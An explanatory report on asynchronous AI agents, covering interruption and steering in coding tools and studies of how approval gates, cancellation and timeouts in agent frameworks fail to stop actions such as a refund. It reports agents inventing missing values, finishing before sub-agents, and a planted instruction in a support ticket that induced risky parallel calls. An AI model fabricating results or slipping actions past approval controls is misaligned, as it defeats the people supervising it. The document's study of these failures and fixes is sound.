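| Odysseys, long web tasks | 8.5% | 34.0% | 162.4 min | 110.3 min | $0.90 |

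The manager helped most on long jobs with several independent parts, such as planning a trip. On Online-Mind2Web, where most tasks are a single chain of steps, extra agents had little to do and the manager's calls added delay. Running the virtual computers also took four times as much memory and processing power per task.

A stronger manager explains only part of the improvement. With Qwen in both roles, success on Odysseys still rose to 32.0%, but the gains on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web shrank to about one point or less.

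Most of the benefit came from changing the plan during the run. In a smaller test on 36 desktop tasks with a weaker worker model, a single agent succeeded 25.0% of the time. Adding a manager that planned once, without revisions, raised this only to 27.8%. Allowing the manager up to five edits raised it to 47.2%, and allowing up to ten raised it to 58.3%. In a test this small, one task changes the success rate by almost three points, but the gap between planning once and allowing ten edits is about 11 tasks.

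If the manager cancels a subtask, the system can discard that sub-agent's computer state, but it can't take back a form the sub-agent has submitted on a live website. Koh and colleagues tested on existing benchmarks, not real users' accounts, and say practical use would require confirmation before high-risk actions.

### Scheduler errors and model errors

A failed refund may look the same to the shop whether the scheduler or the model caused it, but the two need different repairs.

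| What the shop sees | Possible scheduler error | Possible model error |
|---|---|---|
| The refund runs before the policy check ends | The declarations omit the dependency | The model doesn't wait, and nothing in the runtime holds the call |
| The refund never runs | The runtime cancels it after an unrelated failure | The model switches to another request and forgets it |
| The customer receives two refunds | The runtime repeats a call that had succeeded | The model treats a repeated report as new work |
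| The customer hears of a refund that didn't happen | The runtime reports a cancelled call as finished | The model replies before the result arrives |

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle delayed tool results. It used 712 cases, each combining two or three unrelated tasks from a set of 358 checked tasks. After a call, the test environment returned a notice that the result wasn't ready, then delivered the result in a later turn. A good agent would work on another task during the wait and return to the first when the result arrived. The delays were simulated and counted in turns instead of seconds, and the model had to track the dependencies itself.

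GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models, completing 38.06% of the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 32.44%, GPT-5 31.32%, and the weakest, a small Llama model, 1.26%. All of these models are now old. The scores also understate how well the models did on individual tasks, because a case counted only if every task in it was right. GPT-4.1 completed 67.14% of the individual tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 36% of the cases, close to its actual score.

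Longer delays had mixed effects. When Shi and colleagues delayed every result by two turns, GPT-4.1 fell to 26.40%, but Qwen-Max improved from 25.56% to 30.76%.

The weaker models often took the next step in a task before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing values. Some worked on the latest task and neglected earlier ones, or used a tool from one task in another, such as booking a flight while processing data. A runtime with accurate dependencies could have delayed some of the premature calls. It wouldn't have detected a neglected task, because the model hadn't requested the missing call, and it couldn't have detected that a model had invented an order number.

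GPT-4o coped well with AsyncFC but completed only 31.74% of the AsyncTool cases, perhaps partly because AsyncFC let it write a label where it would otherwise have had to wait or guess. The two tests shared some source material, but AsyncTool made the model handle several tasks at once, so the scores aren't a direct comparison of the two designs.

Newer models still struggle when results arrive while they are working. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 200 tasks in which sub-agents reported back during the run. Some reports were late but authoritative, while others were out of date, repeated earlier news or announced a failure. In one task, an agent negotiating a purchase had already saved a $42 agreement when an older offer arrived, and the correct response was to leave the agreement unchanged.

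Each response received a score out of 100, half for what the agent did and half for the final result. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 45.1, and the lowest score was 19.2. Scores averaged 8.6 for repeated reports and 12.2 for sub-agent failures. These figures include zeros for runs that the agent ended before the report arrived.

All nine agents completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one by one (26.0% on average) than when the runtime delivered them together at the end (29.7%). In one run, an agent gave its final answer while a sub-agent still held plans that the task required. The scheduler correctly cancelled the sub-agent when the run ended, so the plans were lost because the model had stopped too early.

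Telling the agent to rebuild its plan after every report added only 2.6 to 3.5 points for the three agents tested, and it increased the number of model calls by 7.5% to 10.2%. Zeng and colleagues didn't report whether the agents followed the instruction.

A more specific instruction worked better in another test, reported in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), in which a lead agent and its sub-agents reconstructed programs from the programs' behaviour. With little guidance, teams whose lead waited for each sub-agent took 3.5 times as long as a single agent. Teams whose lead kept working took only 1.4 times as long, but scored about six points lower than the teams that waited. These leads often acted on partial results or finished before their sub-agents did.

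Detailed guidance, including an instruction to collect every report before answering, closed the gap in scores. But the asynchronous teams then took 3.1 times as long as a single agent, compared with 3.8 times for the teams that waited. Much of the original time saving had apparently come from not waiting for work that mattered. A runtime could enforce the instruction by rejecting a final answer while a required sub-agent is still running.

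### One model doing several things at once

All these agents still write one response at a time, even when their tools run in the background. In AsyncLLM, the system described in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, several copies of a model work at the same time and can see one another's progress. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) built it to find out whether ordinary models could do this without special training. A developer writes the agent as a set of coroutines, pieces of a program that can pause and resume. One might reason about a problem while another summarises the reasoning for the user. They share parts of the model's internal memory, so the second doesn't have to reread everything the first has written.

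All the tests used Qwen 3 models. In one, an agent monitored computer logs for faults such as memory leaks. It ran a quick check on each new piece of the log while slower reasoning ran in the background. With the larger model, this agent identified 56% of the problems correctly, compared with 62% for an ordinary agent that read the whole log before answering. But it had seen only 55% of the log on average when it answered, and it used less than half as many steps of computation. The test had only 34 tasks, so the difference in accuracy is two tasks.

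The agent also needed an instruction to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short. Without it, the agent spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%.

On two collections of video clips, AsyncLLM did better than Mage-VL, a model trained for streaming video. In simple scenarios from the game Doom, it reacted much faster than an agent that stopped to reason before each move, and kept most of the benefit of reasoning. Letting agents write their own coroutines worked well in one Doom scenario and poorly in the other, and the researchers describe this ability as "not yet reliable".

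Running coroutines in parallel is faster, but Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast coroutine may take a harmful action before a slower one can flag it. In the shop, one coroutine could request the refund while another is still reading the policy, so even a correct warning might arrive too late. The refund tool should therefore require the slower coroutine's approval before paying.

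## Interrupting an agent to change its instructions

People can also object too late. While the refund agent is working on order 1182, the customer writes, "Wait, the neighbour has it." Whether the message saves the shop $60 depends on when it arrives and how the runtime handles it.

A steering message is text that the runtime adds to the context of a run in progress. The model reads it at the start of its next turn, and the message doesn't stop anything by itself. An abort signal goes to the runtime, which cuts off the model's current response and starts no further calls. Stopping a tool that is already running requires a separate signal to the program or service running it.

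In Codex's programming interface, described in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, `turn/steer` adds a message to the active run, and a separate command, `turn/interrupt`, requests that the runtime cancel it. A third, experimental command stops everything still running in the background terminals. The sender must include the run's ID with `turn/steer`, so a late correction can't reach a different run.

Steering can't change the model, the working directory or the sandbox policy, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. If a user writes "stay out of the payroll folder" partway through a run, the model has a new instruction but the agent can still open the folder.

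A typed "stop" is also just another message unless the runtime recognises it as a command. As a message, it takes effect only if the model reaches its next turn, reads it and complies. An abort signal doesn't need the model's cooperation, so the runtime can use one to stop a model that wouldn't comply with the message.

### When a typed message reaches the model

Pressing Enter during a Codex run adds the typed text to that run, while Tab holds it for the next one, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* as of May 2026.

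In Claude Code, pressing Enter queues the message. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, as of November 2026, if tools are running, the runtime delivers the message as soon as those calls finish. Most queued commands, however, wait until the run ends. If the shop followed this rule, a "wait" sent during the refund call in turn 4 would reach the agent only after the email had also gone out, because the model requested both calls in the same turn.

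In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter sends queued messages immediately, but it doesn't necessarily stop what the agent is doing. Claude Code normally moves a running shell command or sub-agent to the background, where it continues while the model reads the message. In earlier versions, the same key interrupted the run. Esc does interrupt the run, but Claude Code then sends whatever is still in the queue. If a user has queued "then deploy it" and presses Esc to stop the agent, Claude Code sends that instruction at once unless the user first presses Up to take it back.

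Some settings also change partway through a run. If the user picks a different model, Claude Code uses it from the next request, the kind of mid-task switch that Ganz and colleagues tested.

xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*, GitHub's guide to its Copilot command-line agent and OpenClaw's *Queue steering* describe other products that handle interruptions differently. The table also includes Sema Code, from Wang and colleagues.

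| Product | Text typed during a run | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Joins the current run | Tab holds it for the next run |
| Claude Code | Joins the run when the current tool calls finish | Ctrl+Enter sends it immediately |
| xAI's coding agent | Waits in a queue | A setting lets it join at the next tool or model step; "send now" cancels the run first |
| Copilot | Joins the current run | None, as there is no separate queue |
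| OpenClaw | Joins at the next break between steps, with any other waiting messages | An older mode delivers one message at a time |
| Sema Code | Waits until the agent is idle | The user can abort the run |

Delivering waiting messages together helps when one corrects another. Suppose a customer writes "refund it to my Visa" and then "sorry, Mastercard". Sema Code merges consecutive text messages into one prompt, so the agent reads the correction before acting on either message. In OpenClaw's older mode, the agent could start on the Visa refund before seeing the second message.

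### Four points at which a run can stop

Sema Code handles an interruption differently depending on whether it arrives after planning, before a call, during a call or before the next turn. The table applies its rules to turn 4 of the refund trace, assuming the refund runs before the email.

| When the interruption arrives | What the runtime does | Refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| After planning, before either call starts | Records a cancellation result for each call | Not paid | Not sent |
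| Before a call, when the refund is complete and the email is next | Skips the email and records the cancellation | Paid | Not sent |
| During a call, while the payment service is processing the refund | Checks whether the user has refused the action or aborted the run | Unknown | Not sent if the run aborts |
| Before the next turn, when both calls are complete | Clears any unfinished results and ends the loop | Paid | Sent |

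If the agent is interrupted in the third phase, whether the money stays in the shop's account depends on the payment service. An interruption in the last phase prevents only the agent's closing message.

Refusing and aborting affect the model's later context differently. Sema Code keeps a refusal in the conversation permanently, presumably because it reflects a lasting preference. A user who aborts a run may just want to rephrase the request.

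In Sema Code, one abort signal reaches the main agent and all its sub-agents. But the agents don't share conversation history, so a correction typed to the main agent wouldn't reach the sub-agents in the same way. If the user opens a new session while the agent is working, Sema Code sends the abort signal and lets the old task clear its stored state before the new session begins. This keeps the old conversation out of the new one, but it doesn't undo actions the old task has already taken, such as sending an email. Wang and colleagues describe these mechanisms but don't measure how reliably they work.

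### Why a cancelled call still needs a result

Sema Code records cancellation results because the usual message format requires a result for every call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that does the same for calls that a person cancels and calls that its permission rules deny.

The result also records what happened, so that the model doesn't request the refund again or proceed as if it went through. Agentao's message also includes an instruction not to attempt a denied action another way, such as with a shell command that does the same thing as a forbidden tool.

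This wording suits a refusal better than a correction. If the customer stops the refund because the card has expired, the agent should issue a new refund to another card, but a general instruction not to retry could prevent that. A more useful result would be "Cancelled before it started; the customer wants a different card."

The message should include "before it started" only if the runtime has not yet sent the request to the payment service. Otherwise, it should state that the outcome is unknown, so that the agent looks up the payment before trying again. Jin and colleagues pass cancellation on only to tools that support it. Their runtime also logs an ending for every call, whether it completes, fails or is cancelled, so that no call appears to be running forever. They don't measure how well any of this works.

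### Changing a web task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on a correction once it receives one. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's administration system.

They made three interrupted versions of each task:

- In an addition, the first request leaves out a detail and the later message supplies it.
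- In a revision, the first request contains a mistake and the later message corrects it.
- In a retraction, the first request has an extra requirement and the later message removes it.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the altered requests and the messages. Each pair together had to mean the same as the original task, so that the original answer would still be correct. The researchers checked by hand that each message was necessary.

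For each test, an agent first carried out the altered request to the end. Zou and colleagues then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, such as clicks and text entries, the message arrived after the twelfth. The website stayed as the replayed actions had left it. This tests steering messages, since nothing aborted the model or its tools.

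The main measure is SR(k), the share of runs that succeed within k actions after the interruption:

SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of runs, and τᵢ is the number of actions that run i needs after the interruption to succeed. The bracketed term is 1 if the run succeeds within k actions and 0 if it doesn't. If 83 of 165 runs succeed within 10 actions, SR(10) is about 50%, which is roughly what Opus 4.5 achieved with additions. Its success rate had reached only 55% by 30 actions. The other models levelled off early too, so an agent that hadn't adapted within about 10 actions probably wouldn't adapt later.

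Each pair of percentages in the table shows the final success rate without the message, then with it. The last column shows the average change in output tokens for additions.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Extra tokens, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% | 138 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% | 671 (22%) |
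| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% | 1,699 (44%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% | 186 (20%) |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% | 38 (13%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% | 89 (3%) |

Newer models have since replaced all six, so these rates say little about what current agents can do.

These results also don't show how much harm the interruption did. Zou and colleagues compared interrupted runs with runs that never received the missing information, but not with runs that had the full request from the start. Opus 4.5 failed 45% of the addition tasks, but it might have failed many of those even with the full request. It also succeeded on 30% of the retraction tasks without the supposedly necessary message, so some of the extra requirements evidently didn't change the answer, or the agent ignored them.

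Additions made the agents write more, but the average number of actions changed by one or less for every model. Haiku's output rose by 44%. Its increase was largest on tasks it failed both with and without the message, averaging 2,624 extra tokens.

Corrections could also save work. Five of the six models wrote less when they received a revision, and the same was true for retractions. Opus 4.5 wrote 28% less in both cases. An agent looking for a product that doesn't exist can keep looking for a long time, so even a late correction may save more work than it adds.

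In one map task, the user asked how much longer it would take to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the difference for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the routes before answering. The refund agent could make the same mistake by acknowledging the customer's new card but leaving the old one in the payment form.

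Zou and colleagues also interrupted runs up to three times, mixing additions, revisions and retractions. The table gives the final success rates.

| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
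| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

The scores rose mainly because each message gave the agent information it needed, so the increase doesn't show that interrupting an agent more often improves its work. A fairer comparison is between three messages here and one message in the earlier test, since the agent ended up with the full request in both cases. Opus 4.5 scored 10 to 13 points lower when the information came in three pieces, while Haiku and Sonnet did about as well either way. The evidence that repeated interruptions hurt performance is therefore mixed.

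The researchers also varied the timing of a single interruption, but the published results give the same figures for different models, so readers can't tell from them whether later corrections are harder to handle.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer or call a tool. If a correction arrives during this reasoning, the runtime can hold it until the next turn, or it can stop the model, insert the correction and have the model continue from there.

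In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach on mathematics and programming problems. Their main results are for three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. They first let a model finish reasoning about a problem, then cut that reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its length and inserted an order to answer immediately, a request to hurry, or new information about the problem.

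When the models had to answer immediately, accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning they had already done. But interrupting them early didn't always save time, because on hard problems they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the reasoning appeared in code comments.

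A request to hurry barely affected accuracy on easy problems, but reduced it by up to 30% on hard ones. Much of this drop came from what the researchers call panic, in which a model stops reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining token allowance. Training or prompting a model to reason briefly may not prevent this. With a method that keeps each reasoning step short, Qwen's panic rate on one set of competition problems rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

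The error caused by rushing can be small. In one rushed answer, GPT-OSS had to find the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. It correctly counted 115 winning draws, only one of which won the grand prize, but then gave the probability as 1/105 instead of 1/115.

New information reduced performance the most. Wu and colleagues altered details of each problem and later inserted a correction that restored the original. Performance fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning. The models scored close to zero when they never received the correction, so they hadn't simply memorised the original answers.

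A common cause was self-doubt, in which a model questions the correction and continues with the old version of the problem. This happened even though the system prompt had told the models to expect updates, but it was rare with GPT-OSS. The researchers then added a short statement after the correction, written as if the model had confirmed that the correction came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming tasks. A runtime should add such a statement only when it has verified who sent the message.

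The correction's position mattered less. Placing it inside the model's reasoning worked slightly better than sending it as a new user message, provided the model also received the confirming statement. Both methods worked better than inserting the correction without that statement.

Wu and colleagues expect similar failures in agents that use tools, but they tested only single problems without tools. They also couldn't run the same test on closed models, because the companies' interfaces don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning. Their test differs from steering an agent between tool calls in Claude Code or Codex, where the model receives the user's message at the start of a new response.

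The shop could get the same result by discarding the refund agent's unfinished response and restarting the turn with the customer's message in the context. Wu and colleagues object that restarting wastes useful reasoning, and in their tests continuing with the confirming statement usually took fewer tokens. But reasoning that hasn't yet produced a tool call has no side effects, so discarding it only adds some computing time and a short delay. These matter less than the risk that the next call will refund $60 for a kettle that is next door.

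## Whether approval, cancel and timeout controls stop the action

Once the model has requested the refund, discarding its reasoning no longer helps, so the shop must rely on runtime controls. An approval gate pauses the run before a chosen action until a person approves or rejects it. Cancellation ends a run early, and a timeout ends a run that exceeds a time limit. A supervisor who uses any of these controls would expect the $60 to stay in the shop's account.

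Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what agent frameworks do with finished work when a run restarts. An earlier study by the same researcher, from July 2026, tested approval, cancellation and timeouts in six widely used open-source frameworks. It divides a reliable stop into four guarantees:

- While a run is waiting for approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
- An action that a person rejects never takes place.
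- After a run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
- Once the caller has seen that a run has stopped, none of its actions take effect.

None of the six frameworks kept all four. The tests replaced the model with a script, so the failures had to come from the frameworks.

### Actions that run while a person decides

In turn 4 of the refund trace, the model requests the refund and the email together. Suppose refunds now need a supervisor's approval, and the framework runs calls from the same turn in parallel. The runtime holds the refund and shows it to the supervisor, while the email goes out telling the customer that the money is on its way. The supervisor, who has seen the message about the neighbour, rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email promising it.

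The July study calls this a sibling leak because the email and the refund are part of the same step. Rejection also fails, because the email is sent before anyone can reject it.

An approval request may not stop a payment if the two are on separate branches of a workflow. One branch might pay a customer's refund while another is still waiting for a supervisor to confirm the customer's identity.

Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action runs, but in all five a parallel action ran before the supervisor answered. A faster supervisor wouldn't prevent this, because the parallel action finishes within the step that starts the pause, before the runtime returns control to any program that could deliver the supervisor's answer. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

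The study generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions an approval gate fails to stop. Each workflow was a tree of three to eight steps, with one approval gate and one to three actions that had side effects. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds, and all the steps that are ready run in the same round.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Same round as the gate, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
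| Later round, on another branch | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The shop can therefore hold back the email by making it wait for the refund, which it should do anyway in case the payment fails. It could also require approval for the email, but parallel approvals have had bugs too. According to one public report on LangGraph, three tools paused for approval at the same time and received the same ID, so only one could get its answer.

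The other frameworks went through small hand-written tests instead of random workflows, so the exact boundary is known only for LangGraph.

### Actions that repeat after a pause or a crash

In LangGraph, a developer can require approval by calling an interrupt function partway through a step. When the approver answers, LangGraph reruns the step from its first line and supplies the answer at the interrupt, so anything the step did before the interrupt happens again.

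Suppose the shop's refund step pays the $60 and then asks a supervisor whether to add a $10 voucher. She says yes, and the step restarts and pays the $60 again, so the customer receives $120 and a voucher. The paused step ran again in all 1,000 random workflows.

LangGraph's developers document this behaviour, but it is awkward to work around. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on the forum of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, Anthony asked whether a step can detect that it is resuming. The reply was "Not today." Anthony had found an internal flag that seemed to indicate this, but it also switches on during ordinary retries.

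A better solution is to put the payment in its own task. Khan found that LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and doesn't repeat them after an approval. LlamaIndex Workflows, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework also passed the July study's test, because they keep completed work when a run resumes.

When Khan killed a LangGraph process just after it had saved a task's result, the restarted run repeated the task. A refund that can safely wait a day for a supervisor's answer could therefore still go out twice if the server restarts. Saving progress more often wouldn't fix this, since the result was already in the database.

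A single approval can also trigger the same action several times. If ten servers pick up the same answer from a supervisor at once, each may find the run still waiting before the first has marked the answer as used. All ten then issue the refund. In Khan's tests with shared databases, every competing process went ahead in 36 of 40 configurations, and at least 93% did in the rest. Delivering the same answer twice in sequence did no harm. Khan's optional fix makes each process claim the answer in the database first. In his tests, it let one process go ahead and refused the rest.

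LangGraph lets a developer return to a saved pause and continue from it again, for example to try a different answer. If the first answer was "approve" and the second is "reject", LangGraph records the rejection but still uses the approval. Khan found this in all five LangGraph versions he tested.

### Actions that land after a stop

A runtime can stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. Suppose the payment tool runs on a separate thread and blocks until the payment service replies. Python has no safe way to kill a thread, so when somebody cancels the run, the runtime reports the run as stopped while the thread continues and pays the refund.

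Cancellation usually stops a tool written as a coroutine, because the runtime can interrupt it when it pauses. The July study found that in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, cancellation stopped a coroutine cleanly but didn't stop the same action on a thread. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even the asynchronous tool kept running, because JavaScript can't interrupt that kind of operation from outside. Whether the shop's cancel button works may therefore depend on how the payment tool is written, which the supervisor pressing the button can't know.

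In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes a similar fault in Crewroom, his own desktop program for running agents. When he pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and completed its side effect.

A false record like this could lead an agent to issue the refund again, so Joshi's definition of a true stop also requires that the model later receive only accurate information about what happened. Another failure he lists is an approval window that stays on screen after a run has stopped, where a late click on "Allow" still runs the action. He suggests stopping a run in every phase, including while an approval is open and while the runtime is waiting to retry, then checking for new tool calls and processes that are still running.

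Timeouts can fail in the same way. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so the study imposed one from outside, and in both the action took effect after the deadline. LlamaIndex Workflows had no late effects. The OpenAI Agents SDK cancelled coroutines cleanly and did not allow developers to set a time limit on a blocking tool. That restriction is inconvenient, but it keeps the shop from relying on a limit that wouldn't work.

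CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, waited for the tool to finish before it reported the timeout. CrewAI technically passed, because the action didn't take effect after the reported stop. But if a supervisor set a 10-second limit on a refund that takes 30 seconds, the error message would arrive after the full 30 seconds, when the refund had already gone through.

### The six frameworks compared

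The table gives the results for the versions the July study tested. "Yes" means that the unwanted action took place.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes on a thread, no as a coroutine | Yes, with an outside time limit |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
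| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no as a coroutine | Yes, with an outside time limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no as a coroutine | No, and it refuses limits on blocking tools |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but the error arrives only after the action |

CrewAI has no approval step before an action. Its human-input feature asks for feedback after a tool has run, so a supervisor could comment on the refund but not prevent it. This is arguably worse for the shop than an approval step that some actions get past, although the shop is less likely to mistake this feature for a safeguard.

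Most of these failures are avoidable, since every column except the first has at least one framework that passed in some form. Nobody has yet fixed the sibling leak, probably because the obvious fix would lose some of the speed that developers wanted from running branches in parallel.

CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes clearer cancellation options in Eino, a framework the study didn't test. Developers choose whether a cancellation takes effect immediately, after the model finishes its current response, or after all current tool calls finish. If the run takes too long to reach the chosen point, Eino cancels it immediately. Eino also reports if a run finished before the cancellation could take effect. With the third option, the shop would know that cancelling during turn 4 normally lets both the refund and the email go through.

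### How often a leak would happen

A framework that allows a leak won't necessarily produce one. The model must first put a risky combination of calls in the same turn.

The July study measured how often models do this in ten invented tasks. Each task offered one consequential tool, such as a refund, and two harmless lookups. Each model attempted every task 100 times, and a run counted as risky if the model requested the consequential action and a lookup together. The study also included a smaller live test in LangGraph, using three tasks that had often produced risky plans.

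| Model | Risky plans, ten tasks | Leaks, three tasks run live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek, two versions | 0% | 0 of 300 |

Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 leaked. Every risky plan led to a leak, both in these runs and when the study repeated the GPT-4o test with LlamaIndex Workflows and LangGraph.js.

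But that figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary approval gate fails. In the ten tasks, the call beside the refund is a harmless lookup, so if the shop attached the gate to the refund itself, the runtime would hold the refund and run only the lookup. The live test instead used a fixed workflow with the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other, which was bound to leak once the model had produced the risky plan. The 215 leaks therefore show how often four models produced such a plan on three selected tasks, and confirm that a workflow built this way gives no protection.

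The rates also varied with the task and the service used to access the model. GPT-4o produced a risky plan in 75% of runs on a clean-up task and in none on a transfer task. Claude showed the reverse pattern, with a rate of 34% on the transfer task. Llama's overall rate was close to zero through one intermediary service and 8% through another provider. Most of these models are now old.

The study found a different pattern in more natural tasks. GPT-4o and Claude made tool calls in 431 turns of τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations. Of these turns, 71 contained a consequential action, and none of the 71 also contained a lookup. The models usually looked things up first and then acted.

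Two consequential actions in one turn are a greater concern for the shop, because this happens in turn 4. Claude never did this in τ-bench, but GPT-4o did it in 9 of the 52 turns in which it took a consequential action. In another test, with tasks that called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. Such tasks are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions need at least two changes in 39% of retail tasks and 30% of airline tasks. An attacker can also induce the risky plan deliberately. An instruction planted in a support ticket produced it in 95 of 100 runs with GPT-4o.

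Public bug reports show that some of these failures reach real users, but not how often. The study found 13 direct reports from March 2025 to May 2026 in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six were about repeated work, two about cancelled runs that kept going, and five about parallel approvals. None of those five described an action taking effect while a person was deciding, so this failure, an executed sibling leak, has occurred in tests but has no confirmed public case. Some cases may go unnoticed, since a supervisor who rejects a refund may never learn that the email went out.

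### Temporal as a comparison

A developer might try to avoid these problems by using a more established workflow engine. Temporal, a popular one, records the result of each completed step and, after a crash, reads that record instead of repeating the step. The July study ran the same four tests on Temporal.

In the repetition test, Temporal did not repeat an action that had finished before an approval pause, even when the program was shut down and a new one had to rebuild its state from the full history.

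In Temporal, when one branch waited for approval, a parallel action still went ahead, and a later rejection couldn't stop it. An action that ran past its deadline still took effect after the timeout. Cancellation worked only if the action sent heartbeats, regular signals that it is still running, because Temporal uses these to notify an action of cancellation. A blocking payment call with no heartbeat went through after the caller had seen the cancellation.

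These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and never implies that a pause on one branch holds another. They mean that moving the shop's agents to Temporal would prevent repeated refunds after a restart, but it would require rewriting the workflow and would still leave the email in turn 4 unprotected.

### SoundGate, a check outside the framework

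If actions in one step can run in parallel and an approval holds only its own branch, a framework has three options. It can make the other side effects wait, which slows the step down, or let them go ahead, which causes the leak. It can also check each side effect just before it happens, using a mechanism that the step's own schedule doesn't control.

SoundGate, the program built for the July study, takes this last approach. It runs separately from the agent framework. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the ID of the run, a key that identifies the action, such as `refund:1182`, and a flag that says whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

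1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If this run has already had permission for the same action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it, and the tool acts.

The first rule, the fence, applies when a thread keeps running after a cancellation and then tries to issue the refund. SoundGate blocks the refund because the run is on its list of cancelled runs. The second rule handles a step that restarts after an approval, and the third stops an agent from resubmitting a refund that the supervisor has rejected.

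When every consequential action went through SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. SoundGate also blocked the failures found in all six frameworks, and the same approach worked on Temporal. The person who built SoundGate also ran these tests, but the rules are simple enough to see why they worked.

SoundGate holds only the actions that the developer has marked as needing approval. If the shop marks the refund but not the email, the email still goes out during the pause.

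If the refund tool generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate won't recognise a repeat. But if every refund on order 1182 has the same key, SoundGate will block a legitimate second refund in the same run, such as one for another item in the order. Many payment services use similar keys to recognise repeated requests, so the shop could also prevent double payment there.

SoundGate guarantees that an action gets permission at most once, but not that the action happens. If it records a refund as released and the tool crashes before sending the payment, SoundGate rejects the agent's next attempt as a duplicate, and the customer gets nothing. After such a rejection, the agent should look up the payment instead of assuming that it was sent.

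SoundGate also can't recall an action it has released. If a cancellation arrives after SoundGate has released the refund, the fence can't stop the payment, even if the tool hasn't sent it yet. The fourth guarantee therefore holds only for actions that SoundGate hasn't yet released.

### What SoundGate costs and what the proofs cover

In 20 simulated retail conversations from τ-bench, SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change the agent made. The conversations typically took more than 30 seconds, so nobody would notice the delay. SoundGate refused none of the 20 legitimate changes. If it also writes each decision to a permanent log so its records survive a crash, the delay is typically 7 to 11 milliseconds. With 128 clients using it at once, the logged version handled about 12,000 requests a second.

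The code that connects a tool to SoundGate was only 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. In a large codebase, finding every tool that needs this code would take most of the effort.

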